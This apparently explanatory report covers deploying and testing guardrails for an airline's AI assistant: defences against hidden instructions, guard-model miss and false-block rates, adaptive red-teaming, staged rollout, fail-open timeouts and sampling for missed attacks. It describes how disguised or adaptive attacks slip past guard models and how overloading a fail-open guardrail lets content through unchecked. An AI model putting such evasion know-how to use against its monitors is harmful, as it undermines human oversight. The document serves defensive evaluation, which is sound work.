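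*DefenseComposer* (2026) compared 66 versions of an agent with different combinations of defences against hidden instructions. The unprotected agent completed 80.0% of harmless tasks, and 13.3% of attacks on it succeeded. One defence reduced successful attacks to 4.2% but also cut completed harmless tasks to 52.5%. Another left the attack success rate unchanged at 13.3%. Guard models for text also vary a great deal, and judging one requires both its miss rate and its false-block rate. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them and described PolyGuard-8B as one of the better balanced, with 9.58% misses and 9.11% false blocks on the paper's difficult prompts.

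### Adding up the delays

Running checks in parallel shortens the wait to the time the slowest one takes. If three checks of a customer's message take 40, 90 and 150 milliseconds, the customer waits 150 milliseconds instead of the 280 they would take in sequence. Parallel checks use more computing, because they all run even when the first would have blocked the message. Some checks also can't start until an earlier step finishes. The source checker, for example, needs the generator's draft.

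Average response times hide the slow cases. If each of four parallel checks is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, 3.9% of requests wait for at least one slow check. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) says that teams often give guard models a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the guard models slow down first when traffic rises. It advises testing the product under heavy load with all the guardrails on.

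In a cascade, only some messages incur the second delay. Chen's system ran a quick check on an ordinary processor, which took an average of 38.91 milliseconds and settled 123 of 130 test messages. The other seven also needed 28.80 milliseconds for transfer to a specialised chip and 21.77 for the larger model, 89.48 in all. The average was

(123 × 38.91 + 7 × 89.48) / 130 = 41.63 milliseconds

Sending every message straight to the larger model would have taken about 50.6 milliseconds if each had needed the same transfer, so the cascade saved only nine milliseconds. The quick check was slower than the larger model. An airline that builds a cascade to save time should measure each stage, including the transfers, before assuming the first is fast.

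### Testing before release

A test is useful only if its messages were not used to improve the guardrail. Uber keeps three sets of test messages: clear-cut cases that must never go wrong, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of live traffic. A new version must pass on all three. When an error prompts a change, that example goes into a separate development pool. Near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign stay in the same pool. Otherwise, the airline might fix a guardrail using one copy of a widely shared complaint and then count success on the other copies as proof that the fix works.

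Testing a detector on messages from the same source as its training data can still overstate its performance. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another. None did better than chance, including one that was nearly perfect when both trained and tested on the second collection. Six of the eleven evaluations the team examined included no test on data from a second source.

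The airline should measure the guard model's miss rate separately for each language. If a test set of 300 bad messages includes only 15 in Portuguese and the model catches all 15, its miss rate in Portuguese could still be as high as 18%. The airline should also test with the settings it will use, because a product may need configuring. Google's Model Armor, for example, has a separate setting for multi-language detection.

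Whole conversations need testing too. Shire and Kim used only single messages in English, and Uber's guardrail checks each message separately, though Pal and colleagues plan to extend it to conversations. The airline can write test conversations in which each message is acceptable alone but together they make an unacceptable request. The test should also include harmless conversations, because each message could be blocked by mistake, and customers with complicated problems write the most messages.

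Finally, some testers should be free to change their approach after each failure. A fixed list of attacks shows only whether the guardrail stops those attacks, yet only one of the eleven evaluations in Abbasi and colleagues' audit included testers who adapted. Results also depend on the kind of tester. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a guard model reduced successful attacks from 74% to 3% against an automated tester that knew the defences, but 19% succeeded against a second kind of tester with a thirtieth of the budget. In *TRACE*, disguising the requests cut PolyGuard-8B's F1 score to about 30% when it judged final answers.

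The airline should therefore report such results with the kind of tester, the time allowed and what the tester knew, because "blocks 97% of attacks" means little without these details. It will probably learn more from two or three people with a week and permission to try anything than from another thousand copied attacks.

### Releasing a change

Suppose the airline finds that its guard model blocks questions about carrying a relative's ashes, because nobody put them on the allowlist. An employee could add a line in a minute, and the new wording might also let through something unexpected. Uber's procedure, as Pal and colleagues describe it, would take the change through these steps:

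1. An employee copies the current policy and edits the copy. Nobody edits the version in use.
2. The new version has to meet set targets for misses, false blocks, reliability and speed on the held-out messages.
3. Someone independent reviews it. A model may propose changes, but it can't approve them or alter the labels on test messages.
4. The new version runs in *shadow mode* on a sample of live traffic. The system records its decisions, but customers get the results of the old version.
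5. The new version starts blocking messages for a limited share of traffic, and then for everyone.

The policy stays frozen throughout, so people review the same version that goes live. If something goes wrong, engineers stop the rollout and keep or restore the old version. They can do this without a new software release because Uber distributes policies as settings, separately from the software that runs the guard model.

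In shadow mode, the messages on which the two versions disagree are the most useful to review. If the old version blocks 40 questions about ashes and the new one allows 38 of them, an employee can read all 40 in a few minutes. Disagreement alone doesn't show which version is right, and messages that both versions wrongly allow won't appear among the disagreements.

A limited rollout can also leave some errors undetected. If the new version handles 1% of the airline's traffic for a day, it receives about 1,000 requests, of which five are bad. A jump in false blocks from 3.6% to 10% would be obvious, since it would stop about 100 customers instead of 36. But five bad requests are too few to reveal a doubling of the miss rate, so the airline has to rely on its attack tests to detect that.

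The frozen version should include the policy, the threshold, the guard model's instructions and the exact model. During Yang's study, a supplier answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model from the one requested, and in 36 of those the substitution showed only in a field recorded with each call. The judge from one Claude tier missed 95 of 560 bad actions, compared with 38 in an earlier collection with an older model. The instructions and batch sizes had also changed, so the newer model may not be the whole cause. A change to the model, the instructions or the batch size is reason enough to repeat the tests.

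### When a guardrail times out

A guardrail that gives no answer leaves the system with two choices. It can *fail open*, which means continuing without the check, or *fail closed*, which means stopping. Products differ in what they do unless the customer changes the settings:

- Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error.
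- Cisco's *Fail modes* lists failing open as the default in its DefenseClaw product, both when the gateway is unreachable and when its response is unusable.
- LangWatch blocks the answer by default if a check on the output is unavailable, and customers can choose to let it through.

TrueFoundry offers three guardrail modes. The first only records violations. The second blocks violations but lets messages through if the guardrail itself fails, and the third blocks messages in that case too. TrueFoundry recommends moving through the modes in that order. The second mode is sensible during a rollout, but if an airline forgets to switch to the third, messages will go unchecked during a guardrail outage.

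If the guard model is down for an hour at an average time of day, failing open lets about 21 bad requests through unchecked, while failing closed keeps about 4,150 legitimate customers from getting a normal answer. The choice should depend on how much harm each would do, which differs by task. The airline can let its off-topic check fail open, because an off-topic answer such as a poem does little harm. The refund tool and the main guard model should fail closed. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to overload the guardrail.

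Most failures are single slow calls, so the time limit matters as much as the rule. In Uber's load test, the slowest 1% of calls took at least 77 milliseconds at five calls a second and at least 104 milliseconds at 50 calls a second. If the airline set a limit of 100 milliseconds and 1% of its 200,000 daily checks ran longer, 2,000 checks would time out every day even without an outage. The airline should allow more time or retry once before treating the check as failed.

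The logs need to distinguish between content that was allowed, blocked and not checked. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that an answer without a block signal doesn't prove that the screening ran. During a trial run in monitoring mode, API7 records a timeout as something it would have blocked and tags the reason. An engineer who ignored the tag would count a slow server as a false block. Some content may never be checked. Google's integration, for example, doesn't screen uploaded files such as PDFs.

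A simple alarm can catch a guardrail that has stopped working. Every few minutes, the airline sends a harmless test message that the guardrail should always block, and alerts an engineer if the message gets an answer.

### Finding the misses

Customers complain about false blocks, but somebody who gets past a guardrail has no reason to report it. The daily number of blocks doesn't reveal misses either. The airline's guard model blocks 4,058 messages a day with a 4.7% miss rate, and would block about 4,035 if that rate doubled. That drop is smaller than the variation from one day to the next. A sudden rise in blocks could mean more attacks or more false blocks.

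Pal and colleagues monitor block rates and disagreements between versions to find messages worth reading, but they calculate error rates only from examples with known labels or from samples that people have judged.

False blocks are easy to estimate this way. If employees read 200 random blocked messages and find that 24 deserved it, the guardrail's precision is about 12%, give or take four or five percentage points. Misses are much harder because they are scattered among roughly 96,000 approvals a day. Suppose employees read 3,000 random approvals and find no misses. A useful rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

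upper limit ≈ 3 / number checked

Here that is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 96 misses a day. If 500 requests a day are bad, 96 misses would be a miss rate of 19%, four times the rate in the tests. At the expected 24 misses a day, a sample of 3,000 would still have about a 50% chance of containing none. To rule out more than 24 a day, employees would have to read about 12,000 approvals without finding a miss. At 20 seconds each, that is 67 hours of work.

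A second model can make the search cheaper. It could re-examine the day's approvals overnight, when speed doesn't matter, and pass the suspicious ones to an employee. At GPT-5.2's price in the tests described earlier, this would cost about $50 a day. Uber uses a stronger model in a similar way, without showing it the guardrail's decision, since that might influence its answer. People then judge the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree.

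If the overnight model flags 500 approvals and employees confirm 12 misses, there may be others, because two language models often miss the same things. The airline should therefore keep reading a smaller random sample of the approvals that neither model flagged.

Reviewing only doubtful decisions has the same weakness. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether a guardrail's decision is right. With Qwen3Guard on difficult test data, about 36% of decisions could stand without review while keeping errors among them to 10%. The airline couldn't review the other 64% of 100,000 decisions, but it could use these estimates to choose which ones to read first. The airline would still overlook confident mistakes, which were common among the missed attacks in *Confidently Wrong*.

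Employees should first review the conversations where a miss would do the most harm. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* advises keeping human review for the most critical responses and training the reviewers well. The airline could read every conversation in which the assistant paid an unusually large refund, one in 20 of those in which it promised a refund, and one in 1,000 of those about baggage. To estimate the overall miss rate, it would then have to weight the results, counting each miss in the baggage sample as 1,000.

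Reviewers will read customers' private messages. Uber keeps raw text out of its routine statistics. It samples or redacts the text it retains for debugging, restricts who can read it, and deletes it after a set time. The airline can keep version numbers, decisions and response times for longer, because an employee who later finds a miss needs to know which policy was in force at the time and whether the same version approved similar messages.
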